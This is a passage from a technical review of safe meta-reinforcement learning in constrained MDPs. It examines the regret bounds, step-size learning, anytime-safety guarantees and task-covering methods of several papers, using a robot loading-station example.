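Lemma 3 describes a learner that takes one gradient step per task, but the theorem requires at least two and often far more. The theorem also limits each step size to $1/(2L_\pi)$, where $L_\pi$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The lemma has the smallest curvature in place of $L_\pi$. At the station, a floor of 0.01 makes $L_\pi$ equal to 10,000 and the largest allowed step 0.00005. After the goods change sides, the learner would need about 1,700 steps of that size to halve the squared distance to the new optimum.

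The half of the theorem that uses the squared path length has another term, which Lemma 3 omits. With exact solutions, the full bound for any $b>0$ is

$$2(L_\pi+b)\Delta_1^2+3(L_\pi+b)\,\mathcal S_T+\frac1{2b}\sum_{t=1}^T\|\nabla f_t(\psi_t^*)\|^2.$$

The gradient in the last term vanishes if the minimiser lies strictly inside the permitted set. Only its component along the set matters, since probabilities must add up to one. The gradient doesn't vanish when the optimal policy always takes one action, because the floor stops the starting policy while the loss is still falling. At the station, its squared length is about 0.8 in every task, so the sum grows in proportion to $T$, and even the best choice of $b$ leaves a term of order $\sqrt{T(1+\mathcal S_T)}$. In the slow-drift example that is $\sqrt T$, no better than the path length. The squared version is therefore better only if every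 optimal policy randomises in every state it visits, which optimal policies in a CMDP rarely do.

### A bound without strong convexity

The halving argument also relies on strong convexity, which these losses lack. The path-length bound survives without it if the learner makes no gradient steps and simply copies the last minimiser. Then $\pi_{t,0}=\psi_{t-1}^*$, and because the loss has a slope of at most $L_g$,

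$$f_t(\pi_{t,0})-f_t(\psi_t^*)\le L_g\,\|\psi_{t-1}^*-\psi_t^*\|.$$

Summing gives a dynamic regret of at most $L_g(\Delta_1+\mathcal P_T)$, with a smaller constant than before. In states that the last optimal policy never visited, the learner leaves the starting policy unchanged. When solutions are imperfect, the learner copies the returned policy, adjusted to respect the floor. The bound then uses the path length of those adjusted policies, which the learner can measure, and adds $\mathcal E_T$ instead of $\tilde{\mathcal E}_T$.

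This bound is still very loose for sudden changes. With $L_g=100$, one change of sides at the station adds 136 to the bound, while the divergence actually increases by 4.6. Counting the changes directly is more informative. Copying the last optimum beats the best fixed start if the goods change sides less often than about once in seven tasks.

Comparing the learner with every task's own minimiser also makes one of the paper's definitions nearly empty. Khattar and colleagues define task-relatedness as

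$$V_\psi^2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,|\,\psi_t^*)\big],$$

and write $\hat V_\psi$ for the version that uses returned policies and estimated visitation distributions. If the comparator never changes, the smallest possible $V_\psi$ is $D^*$, apart from the effect of the floor. But if $\psi_t^*$ is the minimiser for task $t$, then $V_\psi^2$ contains only the cost of the floor, which is 0.03 at the station however unrelated the tasks are.

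A comparator that changes only when the mix of tasks changes is more useful. Suppose the goods are on the left in nine tasks out of ten until task 5,000, and on the right in nine out of ten afterwards. A comparator that goes left with probability 0.9 before the change and 0.1 after it has $V_\psi^2=0.325$ and a path length of 1.13, while $D^{*2}$ is 0.693. Lemma 3 is stated for any such sequence, but its proof works only for the individual minimisers, because gradient steps on one task's loss lead towards that task's minimum.

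Orabona's bound for several step sizes run in parallel fills this gap, because it holds for any comparator sequence in the permitted set and needs no strong convexity. It keeps the dynamic regret on the estimated losses to roughly $\sqrt{(1+\mathcal P_T)T}$, where $\mathcal P_T$ is now the path length of the chosen comparator. The average divergence of the starting policies is then at most of order

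$$Y=\hat V_\psi^2+\sqrt{\frac{1+\mathcal P_T}{T}}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}.$$

A comparator that follows the tasks closely lowers the first term of this expression but raises the second. The bound holds for whichever comparator balances the two terms best.

### Learning the step size

In the sequence where the goods move once, the average divergence is 0.031, but a step size based on the worst-case guess of $\ln4$ gives a bound 3.4 times higher than the best step size does. Khattar and colleagues therefore run two online learners in parallel, one for the starting policy and one for the step size.

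Both work on the single-task bound for CRPO. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and action values estimated from samples, this is

$$U_t(\phi,\alpha)=\frac{2f_t(\phi)}{\alpha M}+c_2\alpha+\frac{c_3+c_4\alpha}{\sqrt M},$$

where

$$c_2=\frac{4|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},\qquad c_3=\frac{3+(1-\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad c_4=\frac{3}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The terms with $c_3$ and $c_4$ come from errors in the estimated action values. The first learner, INIT, runs online gradient descent on $\hat f_t(\phi)$ without using the step size. The second, SIM, puts the measured divergence $\hat f_t(\pi_{t,0})$ into $U_t$ and treats the result as a loss for $\alpha$ alone. That loss is convex, but its slope grows without bound as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so the step size has to stay above some fixed $\zeta>0$.

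SIM raises the step size for the next task if the current task's optimum was far from its starting policy, and lowers it otherwise. At the station with a million updates per task, the best step size is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$ for a uniform start and $2.0\times10^{-6}$ for an average divergence of 0.031. CRPO therefore moves less within each new task when it uses experience from earlier ones.

Learning the step size also removes the circularity in Theorem 3.2. Online gradient descent works regardless of where its losses come from, so a loss may depend on the step size the learner has just chosen. Some of the circularity remains in the appendix, which sets SIM's own rate of adjustment using the best step size in hindsight. If the allowed step sizes also have an upper limit, the width of their range can replace the best step size in that calculation.

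Theorem 3.3 combines the two learners. Its proof first replaces the learned step sizes with any fixed value $\kappa$, at the cost of SIM's regret. With $\kappa$ fixed, it replaces the learned starting policies with the comparators $\psi_t^*$, at the cost of INIT's regret divided by $\kappa$. Dividing by $M$, which the printed theorem omits, and restoring a factor of 2, the result is

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\min_{\kappa\ge\zeta}\left\{\frac{2}{\kappa M}\Big(\hat V_\psi^2+\frac{\text{Regret}^{\text{init}}_T+\mathcal E_T}{T}\Big)+c_2\kappa+\frac{c_3+c_4\kappa}{\sqrt M}+\frac{\text{Regret}^{\text{sim}}_T}{T}\right\}.$$

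Although SIM adjusts $\alpha_t$ after every task, its guarantee is only relative to the best constant step size, not to the best step size for each task.

### Why the printed rate does not follow

Corollary 1 puts online gradient descent in both places. With $W_T$ for the bound on dynamic regret from Lemma 3, it arrives at

$$\bar R_i\le\mathcal O\left(\frac{1}{M\sqrt T}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{TM}+\frac{1}{M^{3/4}\sqrt T}\sqrt{\hat V_\psi^2+\frac{W_T+\mathcal E_T}{T}}\right).$$

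The calculation in the appendix doesn't support the claim that the contribution of task-relatedness disappears as $T$ grows, even for tasks with little in common. To find the best $\kappa$, it differentiates the total over all tasks, but counts the term $c_2\kappa$ for only one of them. The resulting step size is too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt T$. Substituting it back correctly gives a bound that rises with the number of tasks.

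The proof also approximates $1/\sqrt{M+\sqrt M}$ by $M^{-1/4}$. For a million updates, the first is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.03. Finally, the result omits the term $c_3/\sqrt M$, which every task contributes.

Minimising over $\kappa$ correctly, with the value of $Y$ given above for INIT's average divergence, yields

$$\bar R_i\le\mathcal O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat V_\psi^2+\sqrt{(1+\mathcal P_T)/T}+\mathcal E_T/T}{M}}+\frac1{\sqrt M}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{MT}}\right).$$

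The last term is SIM's regret, if the range of allowed step sizes shrinks with $M$ at the same rate as the best step size. Terms of order $\hat V_\psi/\sqrt M$ and $1/\sqrt M$ remain no matter how many tasks the learner has seen.

Refining this method could not remove the first of these, because even a learner that used the comparators $\psi_t^*$ and the best fixed step size from the start would have an average upper bound of order $\hat V_\psi/\sqrt M$. Low regret brings the outer learner close to that level, but the corollary as printed would put it far below.

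Khattar and colleagues summarise the corollary in Remark 2 as a rate of

$$\frac{1}{M^{3/4}\sqrt T}\Big(\mathcal E_T+\sqrt{\mathcal E_T/T}+\hat V_\psi^2\Big),$$

which doesn't match the corollary either. It has $\hat V_\psi^2$ where the corollary gives $\hat V_\psi$, so a value of 0.1 would count as 0.01. It leaves out the path length, the very quantity that measures change between tasks. With constant inexactness per task, its first term even grows with $T$, although the corresponding term in the corollary doesn't. The improvement over Theorem 3.2 that the remark claims, in both $M$ and $T$, is therefore unproven. What the learned step size does achieve is to reach the order of Theorem 3.2 without advance knowledge of the tasks, and to allow a comparator that changes.

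The constant term can matter as much as the part that earlier tasks improve. At the station, $c_3$ is 301, so with a million updates the term is 0.30. A uniform starting policy with its best step size adds 0.42, for a total of 0.72. Even a perfect starting policy would leave the 0.30, because it comes from estimation error. A longer policy evaluation within each task can reduce it.

The constraint bounds contain one more estimation term, also of order $1/\sqrt M$. The appendix bounds it by assuming that the accepted policies don't collect much more reward than the constrained optimum. Khattar and colleagues added this assumption to repair a step in Xu and colleagues' proof, which ignored the possibility that accepted policies could do so. For a single constraint, the assumption is unnecessary, apart from evaluation error, because CRPO accepts enough policies to bound the term. By the count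 given earlier, it accepts at least a fraction $1/(2+2\lambda^*)$ of them, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier.

### The first task after a change

A small average can hide one very bad task. In the sequence where the goods move once, the robot begins task 5,001 with a policy that heads into the hazard on 97 per cent of its trips. This policy has a discounted cost of 9.7, against a limit of 1. A uniform starting policy would have a cost of 2.5, and the best fixed starting policy would have a cost of 4.9.

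The guarantee for the returned policy also fails in that task. With a million updates, exact action values and the best step size for the whole sequence, a tolerance of 0.06 is enough in an ordinary task, but the task after the change needs 4.7. A uniform start with its own best step size needs only 0.42 in every task. The learner must choose the tolerance before it can detect a change, so it can either allow a violation of 4.7 in every task or use the small tolerance and have no guarantee when the goods move. If such changes are rare, a bound based on path length stays small on average, but it doesn't limit the violation in any single task.

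### Tasks that follow a Markov chain

A learner that copies the last task's optimum does worst when tasks alternate, even though alternating tasks are perfectly predictable. Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, consider tasks that follow a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next task depend on the current one. Their update, called Follow-the-Last-Parameter-Policy, treats the choice of starting parameters as a separate reinforcement learning problem, in which the tasks are the states and the starting parameters for the next task are the actions. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from data collected under earlier choices, finds a rule that maps each task to the starting parameters for the next.

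The station example suggests how much such a rule could gain. Suppose the goods change sides with the same probability after every task. In the long run they are on each side half the time, so the best fixed start is the same whatever that probability is, while the best start given the last task depends on it. The table shows the average divergence for each strategy, with a floor of 0.01.

| Probability that the goods change sides | Best fixed start | Last task's optimum | Best start given the last task |
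|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 2.32 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 4.61 | 0.03 |

The gain over a fixed start depends on how much the last task helps predict the next. At 50 per cent, the last task gives no information about the next, so the rule can do no better than the fixed start. At 100 per cent, the rule is almost perfect, even though the path length is greatest. Path length does not capture this predictability because it measures only how much the tasks change.

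A rule of this kind requires the learner to recognise which task it has just completed and to have seen enough transitions from similar tasks. The number of possible transitions is the square of the number of kinds of task, so 2 kinds give 4 transitions and 100 kinds give 10,000. If the starting parameters don't affect which task comes next, the outer problem doesn't require long-term planning, because the learner can choose the best start for each transition separately.

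Yuan and colleagues evaluated their method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, on the two-link pendulum Acrobot, and on the simulated robots Half Cheetah and Hopper. They compared it with Khattar and colleagues' method and with variants of the online meta-learning method FTML and the safe reinforcement learning method SAILR.

### Masking unsafe actions

Learning can still be unsafe if the prediction of the next task is wrong, so Yuan and colleagues apply a mask to the learned policy. The mask reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a sufficiently small value whenever the robot acts. They call this all-time safety because it covers the policies used during learning as well as the final one.

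If each unsafe action has cost 1, each safe action has cost 0, and the mask keeps the probability of an unsafe action below $\delta$ at every step, then the expected discounted cost is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee a limit of $d$ with this bound, $\delta$ must be at most $(1-\gamma)d$. For a limit of 1, that means $\delta\le 0.1$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta\le 0.01$ at $\gamma=0.99$. At the station, a mask with $\delta=0.01$ would reduce the cost of the first policy after the change from 9.7 to at most 0.1.

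To do that, the mask must account for the hazard's new position, which the remembered policy has wrong. On a mobile robot, sensors might provide this information before the first trip, but a mask learned from earlier tasks would suppress the wrong action. Small probabilities also add up over a long run. If the probability of an unsafe action is 0.01 per step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps can be as high as 63 per cent.

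A mask that suppresses an action instead of forbidding it keeps the divergence from the optimal policy finite, so it is compatible with CRPO's bound. The mask can still reduce reward where the limit permits some risk. In the grid, the best policy drives through the hazard in 10 per cent of runs and gets a reward of 0.7461. With a mask that allows only 1 per cent, the best reward is 0.7307, and the robot's gain over always taking the detour is only a tenth of the best policy's gain.

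## Constraint satisfaction at every policy update: Xu and Zhu's analysis

A bound on the average violation of returned policies leaves out the policies that the learner runs along the way, and it lets one bad task hide among many good ones. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, aim for anytime safety, which means that every policy the learner runs satisfies the constraints of the task at hand. Their method has two parts: a way of updating a policy that keeps it within the limits, and a way of training a starting policy that is already within them. (Both worked with Yuan on the masking method above, but neither worked on CRPO.)

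Xu and Zhu had earlier studied constrained tasks that arrive one after another in *Online Constrained Meta-Learning* (2023), which covered imitation learning and image classification from few examples. Their upper bounds on the optimality gap and constraint violation combined the outer learner's dynamic regret with the error of generalising from a small sample in each task. In *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, Cho and Sun (2024) built a meta-learner on constrained policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and proved monotonic improvement.

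### One adaptation step

The update uses reward and cost advantages. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, minus the expected reward of following the current policy from $s$. The cost advantage $A_{c_i}(s,a)$ is the same difference for cost $i$. Each advantage averages to zero in every state over actions drawn from the current policy.

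Let $\phi$ be the current policy, and let $\bar D(\pi\,|\,\phi)$ be the KL divergence of a candidate $\pi$ from it, averaged over the states that $\phi$ visits. Xu and Zhu's formula for the new policy is the exact solution of this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\pi\;&\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^\phi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]-\beta_r\bar D(\pi\,|\,\phi)\\ \text{subject to}\;&J_{c_i}(\phi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^\phi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{c_i}(s,a)\big]+\beta_i\bar D(\pi\,|\,\phi)\le d_i+\delta_i.\end{aligned}$$

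The first two terms of the constraint predict the candidate's cost assuming the robot visits each state as often as before. This prediction is slightly wrong because a robot that acts differently also visits different states. The third term adds an allowance for this error that grows with the size of the policy change. The number $\delta_i\ge0$ optionally relaxes the limit and must be zero for strict safety.

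Attaching a multiplier $u_i\ge0$ to each constraint turns this into a separate small problem in every state, and the solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\phi(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\sum_iu_iA_{c_i}(s,a)}{w}\Big),\qquad w=\beta_r+(1-\gamma)\sum_iu_i\beta_i.$$

This resembles CRPO's multiplicative rule, but it handles reward and cost in the same update, whereas CRPO switches between them. A binding constraint penalizes high-cost actions through its multiplier and also increases $w$, which shortens the step. Xu and Zhu find the multipliers by solving the dual problem, which takes little computation because it has only one unknown per constraint, however many parameters the policy has.

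In the single-state loading station, rewards and costs of at most 1 per trip give $\beta_r=18$ and $\beta_c=180$ with the constants discussed below. Suppose the goods are on the left, the hazard is on the right, and the current policy goes to each with probability 0.1. Its discounted reward is 1 and its cost is 1, exactly the limit. The multiplier is then 0.34 and $w$ is 24. After one update, the robot goes to the goods with probability 0.104 and into the hazard with probability 0.098, so the reward rises to 1.04 and the cost falls to 0.98.

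### Why a step cannot make things worse

The proof needs penalties large enough to cover the error in the predictions. A standard bound puts that error at no more than

$$\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_sD_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,|\,\phi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. It comes from multiplying two effects. The change in the visitation distribution is proportional to the change in the policy, and so is the average advantage of the new actions, which means that the error is of second order. Xu and Zhu set $\beta_i$ to the fraction above times a further constant $C$, presumably because their penalty averages the divergence over states, and an average can be much smaller than a maximum. The reward penalty $\beta_r$ has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ fewer, since the objective leaves that factor out.

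With these penalties, the left-hand side of the constraint is at least the new policy's true cost, so any solution with $\delta_i=0$ satisfies $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$. The objective, divided by $1-\gamma$, is at most the true gain in reward. Staying at $\phi$ gives an objective of zero, so the maximum is at least zero and the reward can't fall. If $\phi$ is safe, staying there is permitted, so the problem has a solution. Each step from a safe policy therefore ends with a safe policy, and by induction all the policies are safe.

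The penalty keeps these steps short. At the station, no step can multiply the odds of going to the goods by more than $e^{1/18}\approx1.06$. Getting from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 takes at least 79 steps, and 15 steps reach about 0.2 at most. The penalty is unnecessary there, because a problem with one state has no visitation distribution to change, but the formula must hold for every CMDP. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta_r$ would be 198 instead of 18.

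### Why the first policy must be safe in every task

If the current policy is well outside the limits, the adaptation problem may have no solution. A uniform policy at the station has a cost of 2.5, which is 1.5 too high. Small changes to the policy lower the predicted cost, but as the changes grow, the penalty soon outweighs the reduction. Net of the penalty, the largest reduction possible in a single step is about 0.05.

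A different update might recover from an unsafe initial policy, as CRPO does, but the robot would still have run that policy. The robot chooses its first policy before it has any experience of the new task. Unless it has some other way to identify the task, it must start with the same policy on every task, so that policy has to satisfy the constraints of every task that could occur. Anytime safety on unknown tasks is therefore impossible unless some policy is feasible for all of them.

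Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, state the condition with a margin and call it the simultaneous Slater condition. In terms of costs and limits, it requires a single policy $\bar\pi$ and a single number $\xi>0$ such that

$$J_{\tau,c_i}(\bar\pi)\le d_{\tau,i}-\xi\qquad\text{for every cost }i\text{ and every task }\tau.$$

Their example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task. They attribute the assumption to Xu and Zhu's work as well.

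The condition is stronger than requiring Slater's condition for each task separately. At the station, trips up or down never enter the hazard, so a policy that makes only those trips has a margin of 1 whichever side the hazard is on. If the robot could only go left or right, each task would still have a policy with a margin of 1, which is to always go to the goods. But no single policy would satisfy the constraint in both tasks, because it would have to go left on at most a tenth of its trips and right on at most a tenth, and every trip goes one way or the other.

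Rare tasks restrict the starting policy as much as common ones. Even if the hazard were on the left in only one task in a million, a starting policy for all tasks could go left on at most a tenth of its trips. The policy used above, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, is the closest to the two optimal policies among those that respect both limits. The divergence of either optimal policy from it is $\ln10=2.30$, compared with 1.39 from a uniform start and 0.69 from the best unrestricted start for an even mix of tasks. For CRPO, the bound with the best step size would then require 3.3 times as many updates as the unrestricted start for the same accuracy, but the first policy's cost is 1 instead of 5.

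### Training the starting policy

Xu and Zhu choose the starting policy by its performance after adaptation. Writing $\mathcal A_\tau(\phi)$ for the policy that one step produces from $\phi$ in task $\tau$, the training problem is

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_\tau\big[J_{\tau,r}(\mathcal A_\tau(\phi))\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_{\tau,c_i}(\phi)\le d_{\tau,i}+\delta_i\;\text{ for all }i\text{ and }\tau.$$

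The objective averages over tasks, but the constraint must hold in each task. Khattar and colleagues instead choose the starting policy only by its closeness to the tasks' solutions and do not constrain its cost.

To satisfy so many constraints at once, each iteration of the training algorithm finds the task in which the current policy has the largest violation and takes a gradient step for that task, according to Ni and Kamgarpour. At the station, a policy that goes left too often would first violate the constraint in tasks with the hazard on the left. Steps for those tasks would lower the probability of going left until going right became the worse problem, and so on until both were acceptable. A computer can check every task on a finite training list. If friction or the position of an obstacle varies continuously, the list is only a sample, and a safety margin has to cover the tasks between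 the sampled ones.

The objective raises a computational problem, because its gradient has to pass through the adaptation step. In MAML, a standard meta-learning method, that step is itself a gradient step, from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta+b\nabla J(\theta)$. The gradient of the final reward with respect to the starting parameters is then

$$\big(I+b\nabla^2J(\theta)\big)\nabla J(\theta'),$$

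which contains the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. For a network with 10,000 parameters, it has 100 million entries. Programs can multiply by this matrix without storing it, but each product takes extra computation, and estimates of second derivatives from sampled runs tend to be noisy.

Xu and Zhu avoid computing the Hessian because their adapted policy has an explicit formula. The formula contains the starting policy, its advantages and a few multipliers, but no gradient of the expected reward. Differentiating it once therefore produces only first derivatives.

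### How close one step comes to the optimum

The main theorem compares the adapted policy with a conservatively optimal one. For $\epsilon\ge0$, let $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$ be the policy with the highest reward among those whose costs in task $\tau$ are at most $d_{\tau,i}-\epsilon$. With $\phi^*$ the solution of the training problem and

$$K_r=\frac{4\gamma CA_{\max,r}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad K_i=\frac{4\gamma CA_{\max,i}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad\delta_i=K_i\mathcal R-\epsilon,$$

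the guarantees are

$$\mathbb E_\tau\big[J_{\tau,r}(\mathcal A_\tau(\phi^*))\big]\ge\mathbb E_\tau\big[J_{\tau,r}(\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon})\big]-K_r\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon,\qquad J_{\tau,c_i}(\mathcal A_\tau(\phi^*))-d_{\tau,i}\le K_i\mathcal R-\epsilon.$$

The reward guarantee is an average over tasks, but the cost guarantee holds in every task.

$\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ and $\mathcal R$ measure how much the tasks vary. Let $\bar\phi$ be any feasible policy for the training problem, and let $D_\tau$ be the divergence of $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$ from it. The predicted cost of $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$ is wrong by at most $\beta_iD_\tau$, and the penalty adds another $\beta_iD_\tau$. Since $K_i=2\beta_i$, $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$ is feasible for the adaptation problem starting at $\bar\phi$ whenever $\delta_i\ge K_iD_\tau-\epsilon$. The adapted policy maximises the objective, so its objective value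 is at least that of $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$. Counting the prediction error and the penalty in the same way for the reward shows that the adapted policy's reward falls short of that of $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$ by at most $K_rD_\tau$. The trained start $\phi^*$ is at least as good on average as $\bar\phi$, so the theorem holds if $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ is the average of the $D_\tau$ and $\mathcal R$ is the largest of them.

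The bound shrinks as the tasks become more similar. If one permitted starting policy lies close to all the conservative optima, both measures are small, and if the optima coincide at a permitted starting policy, both are zero. $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ resembles the $D^{*2}$ of Khattar and colleagues, but its common policy must also be safe.

Xu and Zhu single out the two extreme values of $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon=K_i\mathcal R$ makes $\delta_i$ zero, so the adapted policy satisfies the cost limits and strict anytime safety holds, but the theorem then compares the policy's reward only with that of a conservative policy. When $\epsilon=0$, the theorem compares the reward with the true optimum, but the costs may exceed their limits by up to $K_i\mathcal R$.

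The conservative comparison loses little reward in tasks whose margin is much larger than $\epsilon$, as with CRPO's tightened limits. If no policy has a margin of $\epsilon$, then $\pi^*_{\tau,\epsilon}$ doesn't exist. At the station, $K_i$ is 360 and no margin exceeds 1, so having both strict safety and the reward guarantee requires $\mathcal R\le0.0028$. The common starting policy would have to choose every task's best action with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent. It falls far short of this when tasks have goods on opposite sides. The safety proof still covers those tasks because it doesn't involve $\mathcal R$, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee about their reward.

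This limitation comes from analyzing a single short step, which can end near the optimum only if it starts there. Later steps can't lower the reward, so the bound still holds after them, but it doesn't improve with more steps as the CRPO bound does. At the station, with $\epsilon=0$, the shortfall after one step is at most 360 times the average divergence, while the CRPO bound after $M$ updates is 358 times the square root of the ratio of the average divergence to $M$. For an average divergence of 0.01, the bound for one step of Xu and Zhu's method is 3.6, which is about the same as the CRPO bound after 100 updates, and the CRPO bound is lower after more updates.

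### Experiments

Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated problems. Three test robot locomotion (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three test collision avoidance (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). They compared the method with Meta-CPO, which uses constrained policy optimization; Meta-CRPO, which uses the within-task learner of Khattar and colleagues; and MAML with a penalty on cost. Training ran for 300 iterations on Half-Cheetah and 500 on Point-Circle, and the learner then adapted to test tasks for up to 15 steps.

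Xu and Zhu recorded the average reward over the test tasks and the highest cost in any of them, which is the right measure for a guarantee that covers every task. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports better rewards than existing methods, strict compliance with the constraints, and training up to 70 per cent faster and testing up to 50 per cent faster. The speed figures support the case for a closed-form step without second derivatives. Compliance in these runs is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the theorem applies to exact advantages and a learner in a simulator with continuous states has to estimate them.

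### The assumption of a known test task

Ni and Kamgarpour object that Xu and Zhu's guarantees of safe exploration and monotonic improvement assume "that the test task is known". The assumption is reasonable during training, because a simulator can produce as much data as the learner needs from any task. But in the real world, the learner can only run a policy and record what happens.

To take one step from $\phi$ using the formula, a learner needs the expected cost $J_{c_i}(\phi)$ in the new task, the reward and cost advantages of every action in the states that $\phi$ visits, and how often $\phi$ visits them. The multipliers depend on all of these. The penalties also require valid upper bounds on the advantages and on $C$, although the range of training tasks might supply those. Computing the rest exactly requires the task's transition probabilities, rewards and costs. In a small CMDP,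 a learner with that information could solve the linear program for the optimal policy directly and would not need a starting policy.

The proof no longer guarantees safety when estimates replace the exact values. Errors in the advantages matter only in proportion to how much the step changes the policy, so short steps keep their effect small. An error in $J_{c_i}(\phi)$ has its full effect however short the step is. If the learner underestimates the current cost by 0.02, the next policy may exceed the limit by 0.02 even with exact advantages.

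Such errors are most dangerous when the best policy's cost equals the limit, as in the grid. Suppose the current policy takes the robot through the hazard with probability 0.13, so its true cost is 0.117, above the limit of 0.09. There is a more than one in five chance that the robot will enter the hazard ten times or fewer in 100 test runs, which would put the estimated cost within the limit. The learner would then treat an unsafe policy as a safe starting point for the next step.

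The usual remedy is to aim for a limit of $d_i-b$, where the buffer $b$ exceeds the likely estimation error. This requires a positive margin, because the starting policy has to satisfy the tighter limit in every task, which is possible only if $b\le\xi$. A smaller buffer requires more data at each step. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the cost in the grid to within 0.02 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,700 runs, and halving the buffer would quadruple that number. The claim also becomes probabilistic. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each of 15 steps, the chance that at least one policy is unsafe could be as high as 15 per cent, so the confidence per step has to rise with the number of steps.

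CRPO's guarantee has the opposite weakness, since it covers estimation error but not the policies run during learning. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) responds to the limitations of both approaches by including the agent's information about its task in the problem. It frames safety in terms of the situations the agent can still reach given that information, and it aims for safety in every state instead of on average. Ni and Kamgarpour keep the expected-cost constraint and the starting policy that is safe for all tasks, but design the updates for a test task that the learner doesn't know.

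## Safe adaptation bounded by the number of distinct tasks: Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis

During training, Ni and Kamgarpour's method builds a finite list of reference tasks and stores a good policy for each. The tasks are chosen so that nearly every possible task resembles one on the list. When the learner faces a new, unknown task, it only has to find which stored policy works. The number of runs this takes depends on the length of the list.

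Ni and Kamgarpour's setting has two phases. Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm and the learner can try any action in any state. The learner then faces one unknown test task in the real world, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, and every policy it runs there must satisfy the constraint. Khattar and colleagues do not separate training from testing, since each of their $T$ tasks counts towards the average gap and violation.

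Two earlier papers take a similar approach without constraints. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, collect a set of policies that includes a suitable one for nearly every training task. They then try these policies in turn on the new task and drop those whose rewards differ from the prediction. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the tasks form a finite set, known exactly from training. They prove that regret can then be limited to logarithmic growth in the number of runs if each pair of tasks can be distinguished by some action, but that it must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

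### A distance between decision problems

To say that two tasks resemble each other, Ni and Kamgarpour compare the CMDPs themselves. For tasks $i$ and $j$ with the same states and actions, the distance is the largest of four differences:

$$d(i,j)=\max\{\Delta_r,\,\Delta_c,\,\Delta_{\text{start}},\,\Delta_P\}.$$

Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$ are the largest differences in reward and cost for any state and action. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the total variation between the distributions over starting states, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total variation between the transition distributions for any state and action.

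At each step, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the constraint value between $-1$ and 1. The paper requires the expected discounted total of the constraint values to be nonnegative. At the loading station, where the limit is 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a harmless trip has a constraint value of 0.1 and a trip into the hazard has $-0.9$, so the expected total is the slack, the limit minus the expected cost. Swapping the goods and the hazard changes both the reward and the constraint value of a trip to either side by 1, so the two kinds of task are at distance 1.

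The similarity measure $D^*$ compares optimal policies, which a tiny change in the task can alter completely when two very different policies have nearly the same value. The new distance avoids this problem. If two tasks are close under this distance, any policy has similar reward and slack in both, so an optimal policy for one is nearly optimal for the other, even if their optimal policies differ greatly.

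The simulation lemma, a standard result, makes this precise. For any policy, the expected reward and slack differ between the two tasks by at most $L\,d(i,j)$, where

$$L=\frac1{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term adds up the differences in reward or cost over the run. The second is larger because a difference in transitions at one step can put the robot in the wrong state for all later steps. $L$ is 190 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 19,900 at $\gamma=0.99$. (If the tasks also differ in their starting states, the constant for the slack should be slightly larger, 210 at $\gamma=0.9$. The figures below assume that the tasks start alike.)

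### Building the list of reference tasks

The covering number $C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta)$ measures how varied the task distribution $\mathcal D$ is. It is the smallest number of reference tasks such that a task drawn from $\mathcal D$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The station has two kinds of task, so its covering number is 2, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the tasks vary continuously, the covering number grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

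The learner doesn't know the distribution, so the training algorithm works from samples. It draws a batch of $N$ tasks and compares every pair. It then picks the task with the most others within distance $\varepsilon$, removes those it covers, and repeats until at most a share $3\delta$ of the batch remains. If the resulting list $\mathcal U$ is too long for a batch of that size to be reliable, meaning that

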